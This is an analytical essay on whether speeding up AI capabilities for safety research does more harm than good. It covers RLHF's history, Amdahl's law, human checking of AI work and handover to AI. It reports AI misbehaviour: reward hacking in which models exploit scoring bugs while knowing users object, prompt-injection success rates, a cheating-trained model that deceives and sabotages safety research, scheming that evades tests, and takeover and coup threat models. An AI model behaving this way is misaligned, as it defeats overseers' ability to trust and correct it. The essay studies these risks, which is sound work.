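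### What general researchers could reuse

Anything that developers build for safety research may also help them with general research. How much it helps depends on what the score rewards.

| What developers build | What it rewards | Use in general research |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for deception or flattery | Better behaviour | Small, apart from more trustworthy products |
| Contests between saboteurs and monitors | Hiding or spotting sabotage | Moderate, since finding hidden faults is useful everywhere |
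| Expert ratings of safety arguments | Judging arguments | Uncertain |
| Weak-to-strong problems | Learning from unreliable labels | Large |
| Records of research projects | Choosing and running experiments | Large, where the methods are similar |
| Software that runs teams of research agents | Whatever the user chooses | Very large |

Tests for known kinds of misbehaviour are the safest to build and share. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, agents used these tests to change how models behaved, and the agents' best methods left the models' general ability largely unchanged. A company could use the tests to make an assistant more honest, but they would do little to help it build a more capable one.

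Contests about sabotage have a different risk. A developer usually needs a capable saboteur to train the monitor against, and anyone who obtains the saboteur has a model that is good at hiding what it does.

The weak-to-strong problem is much closer to general research. The environment that Wen and colleagues released is built from ordinary chat, maths and programming data. A method that gets good results from unreliable labels would be valuable to any company that lacks correct answers to some of its questions, whether or not it cares about safety.

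Software is the easiest to reuse, because the user only has to swap one score for another. Chen and colleagues' agents share a leaderboard and a forum, read each other's results and send their models to a separate evaluator. The same system would do general research if a programming benchmark replaced the deception benchmark. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes an even more general tool called AutoBenchmark. A person writes one sentence about what a benchmark should target, which need not be safety, and an AI agent produces the tasks, reference solutions and criteria that a computer can check. A second model reviews the agent's work, because the agent could make the tasks look hard by making them impossible.

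But Kirgis and colleagues list many earlier systems in which agents use an automatic score to improve a model or program, and most of these systems were built to improve general ability. When safety researchers adapt one of them, companies learn little that is new.

Expert ratings and research records are the hardest to judge. A model trained on ratings of arguments about AI control learns which objections to a safety plan are serious. It may also get better at choosing experiments, depending on how far trained skills transfer. A record of an interpretability project contains a lot of ordinary machine learning work, such as debugging code or deciding when to abandon a run. Developers could remove those parts and keep the discussions of what a result shows about a model's aims, but with less data the model might learn less about how to do research.

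Developers face a trade-off because the resources with the least spillover help with problems that people can already measure, where AI agents are doing well. Safety research has a greater need for good feedback on open-ended judgement, but any company trying to automate its own research would also want that feedback.

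## Would the same progress have happened anyway?

AI companies spend far more on AI than safety groups do, so if a safety-minded project hadn't built something, a company might soon have built it instead. In that case the project does both less harm and less good.

In the 36-month example, an ability that speeds up safety research by 50% and general progress by 20% raises total preparation from 72 units to 75. If a company would have delivered the same ability three months later, preparation would have reached 74.75 units without the project, so the project adds only 0.25 units, a twelfth of the original gain. An ability that speeds up both by 20% reduces total preparation by six units if nobody else would have built it, and by half a unit, again a twelfth, if a company would have delivered it three months later.

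The harm and the benefit can shrink by different amounts, though. Suppose a company was about to find a method that speeds up general progress by 20%, but would never have adapted it for safety research. Preparation would then total 61 units. A project that finds the method three months earlier and also uses it to speed up safety research by 50% raises the total to 75. Supporters of acceleration therefore have to ask separately whether someone else would have found the method and whether anyone else would have adapted it for safety research.

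### How a safety method became a commercial one

Much of this debate concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then use its scores to train the first model by reinforcement learning. This lets them train for qualities such as helpfulness, which people recognise easily but can't define in a formula.

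In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends OpenAI's early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), some of which Christiano led. The work was meant to prepare for harder problems, such as the risk that a model trained on human judgements gives answers that only look good, or behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop anyone from correcting it. Before 2017, most researchers Christiano talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took little interest in what would go wrong if it worked. A working version would give them a reason to look for fixes.

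The first project, in 2017, went surprisingly well. A test with language models that year didn't look promising enough to expand, but in 2018 Geoffrey Irving started a larger team at OpenAI. The team finished its first version of RLHF for language models in 2019. Christiano later took over the team, and some of its members began to use RLHF in OpenAI's products. OpenAI also used it to train ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022 and had about 100 million monthly users by January, according to the bank UBS.

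Christiano thinks RLHF did little to bring powerful AI closer, because developers could have got nearly as far by training models to imitate good answers. He also argues that as RLHF became more valuable, more people would have had their own reasons to work on it, making it increasingly likely that someone else would have developed it. He adds that safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up. His "wild guess" is that his own work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

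A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* put the effect much higher, crediting RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's success. The commenter thought ChatGPT had drawn about $10 billion of extra investment into AI, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. No other leading company except Anthropic, where many of the staff came from OpenAI, had built its own RLHF system by then. To the commenter, this suggested that RLHF hadn't been about to happen anyway.

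The two sides got closer once they used numbers. The reader guessed that $10 billion was only 2% to 5% of all AI investment in 2023. Christiano thought an increase of that size would bring powerful AI closer by a week or two, and that the release of ChatGPT as a whole had brought it closer by one to four weeks. The reader estimated 8 to 16 weeks, reasoning that the new money would go more directly into general AI research than most AI investment does. If RLHF deserves half the credit, its share of that is one or two months.

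They also disagreed about what RLHF had added. OpenAI had trained one model, text-davinci-002, to imitate answers that human reviewers rated highly, and had trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano saw only a modest difference between them. The reader pointed to the Bing chatbot, which Microsoft had apparently trained without RLHF, and thought it behaved too badly to be commercially viable. Someone else answered that Microsoft had probably trained it poorly, since older models without RLHF didn't have the same faults. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF, because the later OpenAI model may also have had better data and the account of Microsoft's training was an outsider's guess.

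The benefit to safety is uncertain too. Christiano valued RLHF largely because it let people start sooner on follow-up work, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. But most of this work didn't go well on GPT-3, and it turned out to need models about a hundred times larger than Christiano had expected. Safety researchers could have worked on methods that suit small models while waiting for someone else to develop RLHF. Christiano finds this the most compelling argument that the early work on RLHF achieved little. Companies could sell a more helpful chatbot straight away, but an early start helped safety only if the follow-up work was ready to begin.

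### Do small pushes grow?

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI safety company Conjecture, is a direct reply to Christiano. Conjecture says people shouldn't assume a discovery is about to happen just because it looks obvious to them. Few researchers work at the cutting edge of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure. Conjecture also argues that progress compounds, so a small push today can bring dangerous AI much closer.

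Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind, objected to the last point in the comments on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*. If capability C grows exponentially, so that dC/dt = kC, and someone raises C by as much as the whole field would have in a week, every later milestone arrives a week sooner. Compounding does not increase that gain. In Conjecture's graph, the "small" push skipped a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe.

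Shah's reasoning also applies to models in which progress speeds up more sharply, as long as its speed depends only on how capable AI already is. In these models, the push takes the world to a point it would have reached a week later. To have a larger effect, the push has to change something else, such as how much investors will spend. Christiano's critic believes ChatGPT did increase spending, but that claim needs separate evidence.

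A push can also have a smaller effect than it first seems. Christiano argued that avoiding RLHF would create an overhang, a gap between what AI systems can do and what people have got out of them. People would underestimate AI for longer and then catch up abruptly. One commenter on Conjecture's reply guessed that making AI look a year more advanced would bring powerful AI forward by only half a year, because building chips and training staff would still take time. The world would lose a year at today's level of AI but spend half a year longer at more dangerous levels, where researchers can study the real problems. If time at those levels is twice as useful for safety, the gain would equal the loss.

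The evidence for this is weak. Another commenter described unpublished work at AI Impacts, a research group, on past advances in AI and other technologies. A large advance didn't seem to change the rate of later progress, so a later slowdown apparently didn't cancel the time gained. But the data were limited and the analysis was preliminary. The commenter who proposed the exchange also thought that faster progress had probably done more harm than good since about GPT-3.

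Conjecture replies that nobody can use up an overhang without discovering new capabilities. Its example is step-by-step prompting, which a small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew about for a few years before it became widely known. Conjecture thinks this delay slowed AI progress drastically. A commenter thought the delay had made almost no difference, because AI labs had discussed the idea many times and it caught on when models became good enough to benefit. If the commenter is right, step-by-step prompting, the discovery behind today's reasoning models, is a poor example of a discovery that a safety researcher could give away.

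Conjecture also warns that the effects would add up if every safety researcher dismissed their own as small. One commenter's estimate already allows for this because it covers the whole field. The commenter guesses that safety researchers make up 1% to 10% of AI researchers, that they speed up general progress a tenth as much as they would if they worked on it directly, and that bringing general progress forward by a month does ten times as much harm as bringing safety research forward by a month does good. Multiplying these guesses puts the harm from spillover at 1% to 10% of the value of the safety work.

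The table shows how the result depends on the middle guess.

| How much safety researchers speed up general progress, compared with working on it directly | Harm as a share of the benefit, if they are 1% of researchers | Harm as a share of the benefit, if they are 10% |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth as much | 1% | 10% |
| Just as much | 10% | 100% |
| Ten times as much | 100% | 1,000% |

The commenter chose the top row but said that people who worry about spillover often place good alignment work in the bottom row. A project to improve conceptual reasoning probably belongs lower in the table than most safety research, because it improves a capability on purpose. A commenter on Conjecture's reply similarly described deliberate work on capabilities as a much bigger concern than the side effects of ordinary safety research, and Conjecture agreed. Christiano's defence of RLHF therefore doesn't automatically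 apply to differential acceleration.

### The charge of inconsistency

One critic of acceleration accuses some supporters of changing their assumptions between arguments. When they describe the benefits, they say that companies are ignoring conceptual reasoning and that a small team could improve it a lot. But when they discuss spillover, they say that companies have invested billions and already found all the easy improvements, so a small team could hardly speed up AI. The critic finds it hard to believe that the work is tractable and overlaps with general capabilities, yet general research has no easy gains left. If a small team can easily improve an ability that general research also needs, then general research still has an easy gain left.

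A reader had put a similar dilemma to Christiano, arguing that the work achieved nothing if people would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefit. By the reader's logic, scaling up language models had no effect on AI progress either, since somebody would have done it eventually. This is a good answer to the claim that the work achieved nothing, but it also means supporters can't dismiss the harm just because someone else would have caused it later.

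A supporter can still hold all three beliefs if the same discovery helps safety research much more than it helps general research. Suppose a project speeds up safety research by 5% and general progress by 0.5%. If calendar-bound work adds as much protection as research does, the project is worthwhile as long as it speeds up safety research by more than about 1%, so 5% is clearly enough. The project overlapped with general research, but general research had little left to gain from it. The supporter then has to defend the ten-to-one ratio, which the size of companies' budgets doesn't establish.

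More often, supporters say that companies neglect abilities they can't sell. This would explain why easy gains remain, but spillover could still be large. A company that uses AI in its own research benefits from good research judgement even if no customer would pay for it. It may overlook a way to improve that judgement because the results are hard to measure, then adopt the method as soon as someone else shows that it works. RLHF followed much the same course. Safety researchers could make a difference because other companies had neglected it, and those companies could then learn from their work.

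The argument for speeding up a tool because companies would otherwise neglect it is stronger when the tool is both hard to sell and of little use in their own research. For example, an AI inspector that checks whether two governments are keeping a treaty would do little to help anyone train a stronger model. Conceptual reasoning is much closer to what AI companies want for themselves, so the argument is weaker there.

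The critic adds that developers of open-source models may be easier to speed up than the leading companies. A method that a leading company already knows could therefore still cause spillover if a safety group published it. However, the critic accepts that a project that improves nothing does no harm beyond wasting money and time.

### How early gains wash out

Even if a push speeds up a capability, the gain may not last. Forethought points out that investors will already have funded many of the best opportunities, and that a donor's money may replace what a company would have spent. Suppose a charity pays for a forecasting tool that a company was planning to build, and the company drops its plan. Unless the charity keeps paying, the tool ends up about as good as it would have been anyway. If the company spends the savings on general AI research, the charity has in effect funded that research.

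Cheaper automation can have the same result later. Two years from now, a team of AI agents might build in a week a tool that takes ten engineers a year to build today. Whoever builds it now gets to use it two years before others, but gains no lasting lead.

Forethought therefore expects strong, long-lasting boosts to be rare. It still thinks a push can be worthwhile if it comes at a crucial time or if its effects last a reasonable while, perhaps because early progress makes further progress easier.

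The market may take a year or two to catch up with a deliberate effort to speed up a capability, and it is less likely to catch up on some kinds of work than on others. Forethought recommends work that the market rewards poorly and work that AI will be slow to automate, such as anything that needs human input or experiments on living things. It also prefers building high-quality datasets to building software around a particular model.

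Expert ratings of safety arguments do well by these standards. They take many hours of human work, few customers would pay for them, and developers can use them to train one model after another. But if they also improve research judgement, that spillover lasts as long as the benefit does, because anyone with a copy of a good dataset can keep using it.

Timing is harder to plan. If people build a tool years before the crucial moment, others have time to catch up, and if they start too late, they miss that moment. RLHF arrived years before models were strong enough for the safety work that was supposed to follow.

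Forethought also suggests demonstrating that an application is valuable so that companies invest in it. This could achieve far more than a charity could with its own budget, but the charity gives up control over what the companies do next. ChatGPT was a very effective demonstration, and if Christiano's critic is right, most of the response went into general progress.

### Where the people come from

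A project needs money and staff, and the staff would otherwise have done other work. Forethought suggests that negotiation tools could slow general progress by drawing talent away from it, but that is true only if the people who build them would otherwise have worked on core AI progress. If a start-up hires them from safety groups, it takes staff from safety research and none from core AI work.

Safety research has few people to spare. One count of AI safety organisations found about 600 people in technical research in 2025, twice as many as in 2022. Another 500 worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical matters, up from 100. The true numbers are higher, because the count missed many academics and Chinese research groups.

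*Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to*, a column by Parmy Olson in Mint, reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had 373 full-time safety staff between them, about 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. The business intelligence firm Glass.ai made the estimates from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and other public sources. xAI didn't reply, and the other three companies said the estimates were too low but didn't give their own figures. Anthropic said safety was part of the work of all its key teams, which makes a headcount hard to interpret.

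Moving researchers between the two fields affects safety research more because it is a much smaller field. Suppose 60 people leave a technical safety field of 600 for a general research field of 10,000. Safety research loses 10% of its staff, while general research gains 0.6%. General research speeds up by less than 0.6%, because researchers get in each other's way and share limited compute. One safety researcher guesses that 10% more staff would speed up general research by about 3%. At that rate, the 60 people would speed it up by about 0.2%.

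The same arithmetic favours training programmes, even if many of their graduates end up in general research. If a programme sent 500 people into safety research and 500 into general research, a safety field of 1,000 would grow by 50%, while a general field of 10,000 would grow by only 5%.

In practice, few graduates seem to move into capabilities work. In 2024, MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, surveyed the alumni of its first four rounds. Richards reports that 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were doing alignment or control research and one person (1.4%) worked on AI capabilities, although *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* mentions three alumni who chose that answer. Even three is a small number, but people who had left safety work may have been less likely to reply.

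Headcounts can also miss the most important moves, because a few exceptional researchers may do more for general progress than hundreds of others. Christiano thinks the strongest argument that the early work at OpenAI did harm is about safety-minded people helping to train language models, rather than about RLHF itself.

Acceleration projects take people from other safety work too. If 30% of safety researchers switched to such projects, roughly as Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend, the remaining 70% would need to be about 43% more productive to get as much done as before.

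AI workers could make this shortage less important. At the hourly costs in Chen and colleagues' experiment, $1 million buys 250,000 hours of an agent's work or fewer than 7,000 hours of a person's. A small safety group with enough money could run projects that used to need a large staff. But general research teams can buy the same labour and have much more money to spend on it.

AI may also mainly replace newcomers, whom safety research already has in good supply. AI safety research fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, and many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. But organisations struggle to find senior researchers who can supervise newcomers, so they look for recruits who can work without much guidance. Advances in AI are shifting demand further towards experienced people. AI agents need supervision too, so adding more of them could worsen the shortage of experienced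 researchers. An AI that could supervise research well would relieve that shortage, but general research teams would want it just as much.

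## Is a lack of capability what holds safety research back?

Better reasoning helps safety research only to the extent that poor reasoning slows it down. People also have to run experiments, check the results and decide which AI systems to trust, and any of these could slow the research more than poor reasoning does.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speedup of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If that part takes a share p of the time and becomes s times as fast, then:

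speedup of the whole job = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Suppose conceptual reasoning takes four months of a ten-month safety project, and AI makes that reasoning ten times as fast. The reasoning then takes 0.4 months, but the other six months of work remain, so the whole project takes 6.4 months and is only about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the reasoning were instant, the project would be only about 1.7 times as fast.

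The law underestimates the speedup if better reasoning also shortens the other stages. A researcher who thinks more clearly might skip uninformative experiments. If that cut the other stages from six months to four, the project would go 2.3 times as fast.

### When people have to check the work

Now suppose coding and experiments take three of the other six months, and people spend the remaining three checking the work. The table shows how many months the project lasts as AI takes over more of it.

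| What AI changes | Reasoning | Coding and experiments | Human checking | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Reasoning is 10 times as fast | 0.4 | 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Coding and experiments are 10 times as fast too | 0.4 | 0.3 | 3 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| The same, but reasoning is 100 times as fast | 0.04 | 0.3 | 3 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Reasoning, coding and experiments are 10 times as fast, and checking takes half as long | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
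| The same, but checking takes twice as long | 0.4 | 0.3 | 6 | 6.7 | 1.5 |

Once AI does everything else quickly, human checking takes up about four fifths of the project's time. Halving the checking time then saves far more time than making the AI's reasoning another ten times as fast.

The last row may be the most realistic for conceptual work, because people have to learn from scratch what the AI worked out. Greenblatt and Stastny of Redwood Research expect that in some important fields, people could need years, or at least many months, to check a project that would take them several years to do.

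General research suffers less from this where a computer can score the results. A general project might need four months of reasoning, five and a half months of coding and experiments, and half a month of human checking. If AI has already made the coding and experiments ten times as fast, a tenfold boost to reasoning makes this project 3.5 times as fast. The same boost makes the safety project only twice as fast. Scarce chips could narrow the gap by slowing the general project's experiments.

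A handover removes the checking, but people still need time to prepare for it. Greenblatt and Stastny use Amdahl's law to argue that the AI's speed then matters little. If preparation takes three months and the AI has to do research that would take people two years, an AI that works 20 times as fast as people finishes after 4.2 months, and one that works 500 times as fast finishes after just over three. But if the research would take people 25 years, as in the easiest case of the early-handover arithmetic, the slower AI needs 18 months in total and the faster one less than four. Their argument therefore holds only if the job is fairly small, or if the first AI can find more time or build a faster successor.

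### Able and trustworthy

The critic who compared AI's weaknesses in safety research and general research also thinks trust is scarcer than ability. People need both before they can hand over conceptual alignment research, because the AI must be good at the research and do it honestly. Current models flatter users, lie and sometimes depart from the character their developers tried to give them, and the critic expects more such failures as training methods become more extreme. But ability will probably come with larger models, or because companies want AI with good research judgement.

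An equal improvement helps more when it goes to the requirement that is less likely to be met. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a company's AI will be capable enough in time and, independently, a 30% chance that it will be trustworthy. The chance of both is 24%. Raising the chance that it is capable enough by ten percentage points brings this to 27%, while raising the chance that it is trustworthy by ten points brings it to 32%. If the starting figures were swapped, improving capability would help more.

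The critic concludes that direct alignment work would help a handover at least as much as faster conceptual reasoning would, even without counting spillover. One example is making models behave the same way whether or not they recognise that they are being tested. This would make safety tests more informative, help plans that don't involve a handover, and do little to speed up general research.

Other alignment work does have spillover. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made chatbots much easier to sell, and the critic accepts that an AI agent that cheats less would also be a better assistant for general research. Greenblatt and Stastny expect companies to fix many alignment problems for this reason, at least those that visibly slow their own research. But they see no commercial pressure to get rid of scheming, because a scheming AI tries to look good on every test a customer might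 run. Scheming is therefore a strong candidate for direct work, since companies will neglect it and fixing it would add little to what they can sell.

Greenblatt and Stastny partly agree with the critic about the source of the danger. For a careful developer with months of lead time, they think most of the remaining risk comes from scheming. On the path they expect by default, they attribute somewhat more of the risk to AI that isn't aligned, wise or competent enough. This second category includes both problems of ability and problems of trust. An AI might write shallow philosophy because it can't do better, or because its training only rewarded philosophy that looked good. They admit that people often won't be able to tell which.

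Some people take the trust objection further and think AI will remain unhelpful or unsafe for this work until people make radical progress on alignment themselves. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith rejects this view. If AI speeds up general research while alignment research still depends on human labour, he expects AI to quite quickly become too capable to control, unless people hold back its development.

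This is a good reason to want AI's help with safety research, but it doesn't show that AI's lack of ability is stopping people from getting it. Carlsmith's main worries are that people may fail to get good work from AI or to recognise it, that AI may sabotage safety research in particular, and that AI able to do the research may also be able to seize power. More capable AI would do little to address the first two worries and might make the third worse.

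### How much trustworthiness varies

Tests of cheating give some idea of how much capable models differ in trustworthiness. In December 2026 the AI safety start-up Gray Swan published rates of reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score through a loophole without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least across 25 scenarios, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 4.1%. Some models cheated more than half the time, including xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%).

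The models ranked differently in another Gray Swan test, which hid malicious instructions in material they had to read. Two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, resisted best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that attackers succeeded 64.7% of the time against the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A company that chose an AI for safety research by its cheating rate alone could end up with one that outsiders can easily hijack.

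Even the best rate is high for a handover. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan says developers should aim for very close to 0%, because agents get many opportunities to cheat each day. An AI that cheats 0.8% of the time has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities, if each is independent. Greenblatt and Stastny imagine up to hundreds of thousands of copies working for months. However, most real tasks are probably less tempting than Gray Swan's scenarios, and a few dishonest results might do little harm if other copies caught them.

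Cheating often has little to do with a lack of understanding. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code, even though they showed that they knew users didn't want this and disowned such strategies when asked. Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces one of METR's comparisons, in which a model cheated in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, and 95% when told to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. Better conceptual reasoning wouldn't have given this model any new knowledge of what users wanted.

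Whether more capable models cheat more is unclear. Rogero's review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes one study in which they generally did, except for OpenAI's GPT models, another in which they did, except for Anthropic's Claude models, and a third that found the opposite. Task difficulty may explain some of the disagreement. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a step meant to verify the answer. According to Rogero, it found that models that behave well on the standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions.

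This gives supporters of acceleration a partial reply. If models cheat mainly when they are stuck, a more capable model should cheat less on any given task. But people would also give it harder tasks, and even experts are stuck on the hardest questions in alignment research.

A company that doesn't trust its model not to cheat also can't be sure how capable the model is. Rogero reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often on METR's software tasks that METR didn't treat the results as a reliable measure of the model's ability. An AI auditor reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a programming benchmark and judged that the model had looked up a known solution in 63% of the successful ones.

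Anthropic found that a model which learned to cheat in training also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Ordinary training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complicated tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed, so that it was following instructions when it cheated, worked better. Rogero says that this method still has gaps and that nobody understands well why it works. The method is an example of the inexpensive, direct work on trust that the critic has in mind.

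Low cheating rates would be weaker evidence about scheming, because a scheming AI has good reason to behave well on a test it recognises. AI agents have also sometimes got around their developers' controls, so those controls can't fully replace trust.

### Replies to the trust objection

Supporters of acceleration can accept that trust is scarce and argue that better reasoning reduces how much of it is needed. A weaker model that reasons well enough for a handover may be less likely to scheme than a stronger one. Carlsmith uses the term "sweet spot" for the period when AI can already improve safety dramatically but can't yet seize power from people who are taking precautions. During this period, people can get help from AI without relying entirely on its good intentions.

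Suppose general ability rises by one point a month. AI becomes good enough for safety research at 60 points and able to seize power at 66, so the sweet spot lasts six months. If a boost to conceptual reasoning makes AI good enough at 57 points, the sweet spot lasts nine months. If spillover also speeds up general progress by 20%, the sweet spot lasts seven and a half months, still longer than without the boost. But if better reasoning also lets AI seize power at 64 points instead of 66, the sweet spot lasts only 5.8 months, slightly less than without the boost.

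Carlsmith isn't sure that there will be a sweet spot, or that it will last long enough to be useful. People can also lengthen it by making it harder for AI to seize power. That requires better security and monitoring, which don't make the AI itself more capable.

Another reply is that people can check some safety work, so that work requires less trust in the AI. AI agents have already beaten experienced researchers at reducing known, measurable kinds of misbehaviour. Other work becomes easier to check later. One reader of the handover plan pointed out that perhaps nobody can judge an AI's strategic advice today, but in six months people can see whether its predictions came true. Waiting doesn't help with everything, since experts may still disagree after two years about whether an interpretability result means what its author thinks.

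Greenblatt and Stastny suggest several tests for work that people can't check directly:

- People could give the AI a problem from a field that they understand better, such as string theory, after removing the known answers from its training data. They could also ask it to rediscover research that safety organisations have never published.
- They could deliberately train some models with worse feedback or on shorter tasks, and see how quickly the models' behaviour on hard tasks gets worse. If small differences in feedback matter a lot, the best feedback people can give probably won't be good enough either.
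- They could run a long trial. If the AI would work for five months after a handover at 50 times human speed, a one-month trial would cover about four years' worth of human research. People might then need years to check the result.

All of these tests depend on the AI not trying to fool the testers, so they help least with scheming, the problem the critic's objection makes most pressing.

People could also hand over research to AI gradually. If an AI seems safe to trust with everything except strategy, people can keep making the strategic decisions until a later AI is good enough. They then need to trust AI less at first, but by Amdahl's law, the time they take to make those decisions will soon limit how fast the research goes.

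Finally, good advice can be useful even if people don't fully trust the adviser. If an AI argues that its developer should slow down, people can examine the argument themselves. One reader thought it would help a lot if everyone who asked an AI about the situation heard that the world should slow down and coordinate. Carlsmith notes that AI may be able to help with coordination before it can do alignment research, so this benefit could arrive early.

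The people with the power to slow down AI development may not listen. Greenblatt and Stastny describe company leaders choosing between two futures. In one, they have a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% chance of an AI takeover. In the other, they have a 20% chance of building it, with no risk of a takeover. An AI that correctly describes these odds will do little to change the minds of leaders who prefer the first future.

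### When a boost backfires

The supporter who did the arithmetic on an early handover also listed conditions under which boosting conceptual reasoning would do less good or even cause harm.

One possibility is that no company ever hands safety research over to AI. Human checking would then remain the bottleneck, but boosting safety-relevant capabilities would still make a scheming AI better at reasoning. This scenario is quite plausible. Greenblatt and Stastny worry in particular that companies will hand over only the work that makes money. They would then take on most of the risk of a handover while people still struggled with the safety questions that are hardest to check. A boost would still help with whatever safety work people could check, but it would be worthwhile only if it had very little spillover.

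A boost can also backfire if a company fixes the date of the handover in advance, because its model will then be just as large but better at working out how to evade its developers. Competition makes a fixed date likely, because a company that has planned around a rival's next release may not stop training early even if its model already reasons well enough. The boost would still help in one way, since an AI with better judgement would deal better with the reckless rival. Whether the company gains overall depends on whether the rival or its own AI is the greater threat. The company could avoid the problem by committing to stop training once a model passes an agreed test of judgement.

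The argument also assumes that the leading developer is careful and will slow down to reduce risk. A careless developer would probably use better reasoning to go faster. This is a serious problem for anyone who publishes a benchmark or dataset, because a careless rival could use it to improve its AI's research judgement and shorten the careful developer's lead. Keeping the material private would help, but it would also prevent other safety researchers from checking it. On the other hand, a careless developer may hand AI development over to its AI whatever anyone advises. If that AI happens to be aligned, good judgement could keep it from building a dangerous successor.

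A reader of the early-handover argument added a further case, in which an AI has aims that conflict with people's but hasn't thought about them enough to notice. Better conceptual reasoning might help it notice. A second reader suggested this is a reason to improve reasoning early, while models still write out their thoughts in readable text and aren't yet good at hiding them. If an AI is going to discover such a conflict, people are better off if it does so under supervision than after a handover. But finding the conflict early helps only if developers act on it, instead of training the AI until the warning signs disappear.

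The risk of a coup is perhaps the hardest condition for supporters to deal with. The leaders of an AI company or a government might use AI to take power illegally, and planning a coup draws on much the same strategic reasoning and forecasting as managing the risks from AI. Supervision is a good defence against a scheming AI but a much weaker one against a coup, because the people planning the coup may be in charge of the supervision. Making the AI loyal to its developer does not help either. The AI would have to refuse some of the developer's orders, and outsiders would need a way to confirm that nobody had trained it to obey those orders.
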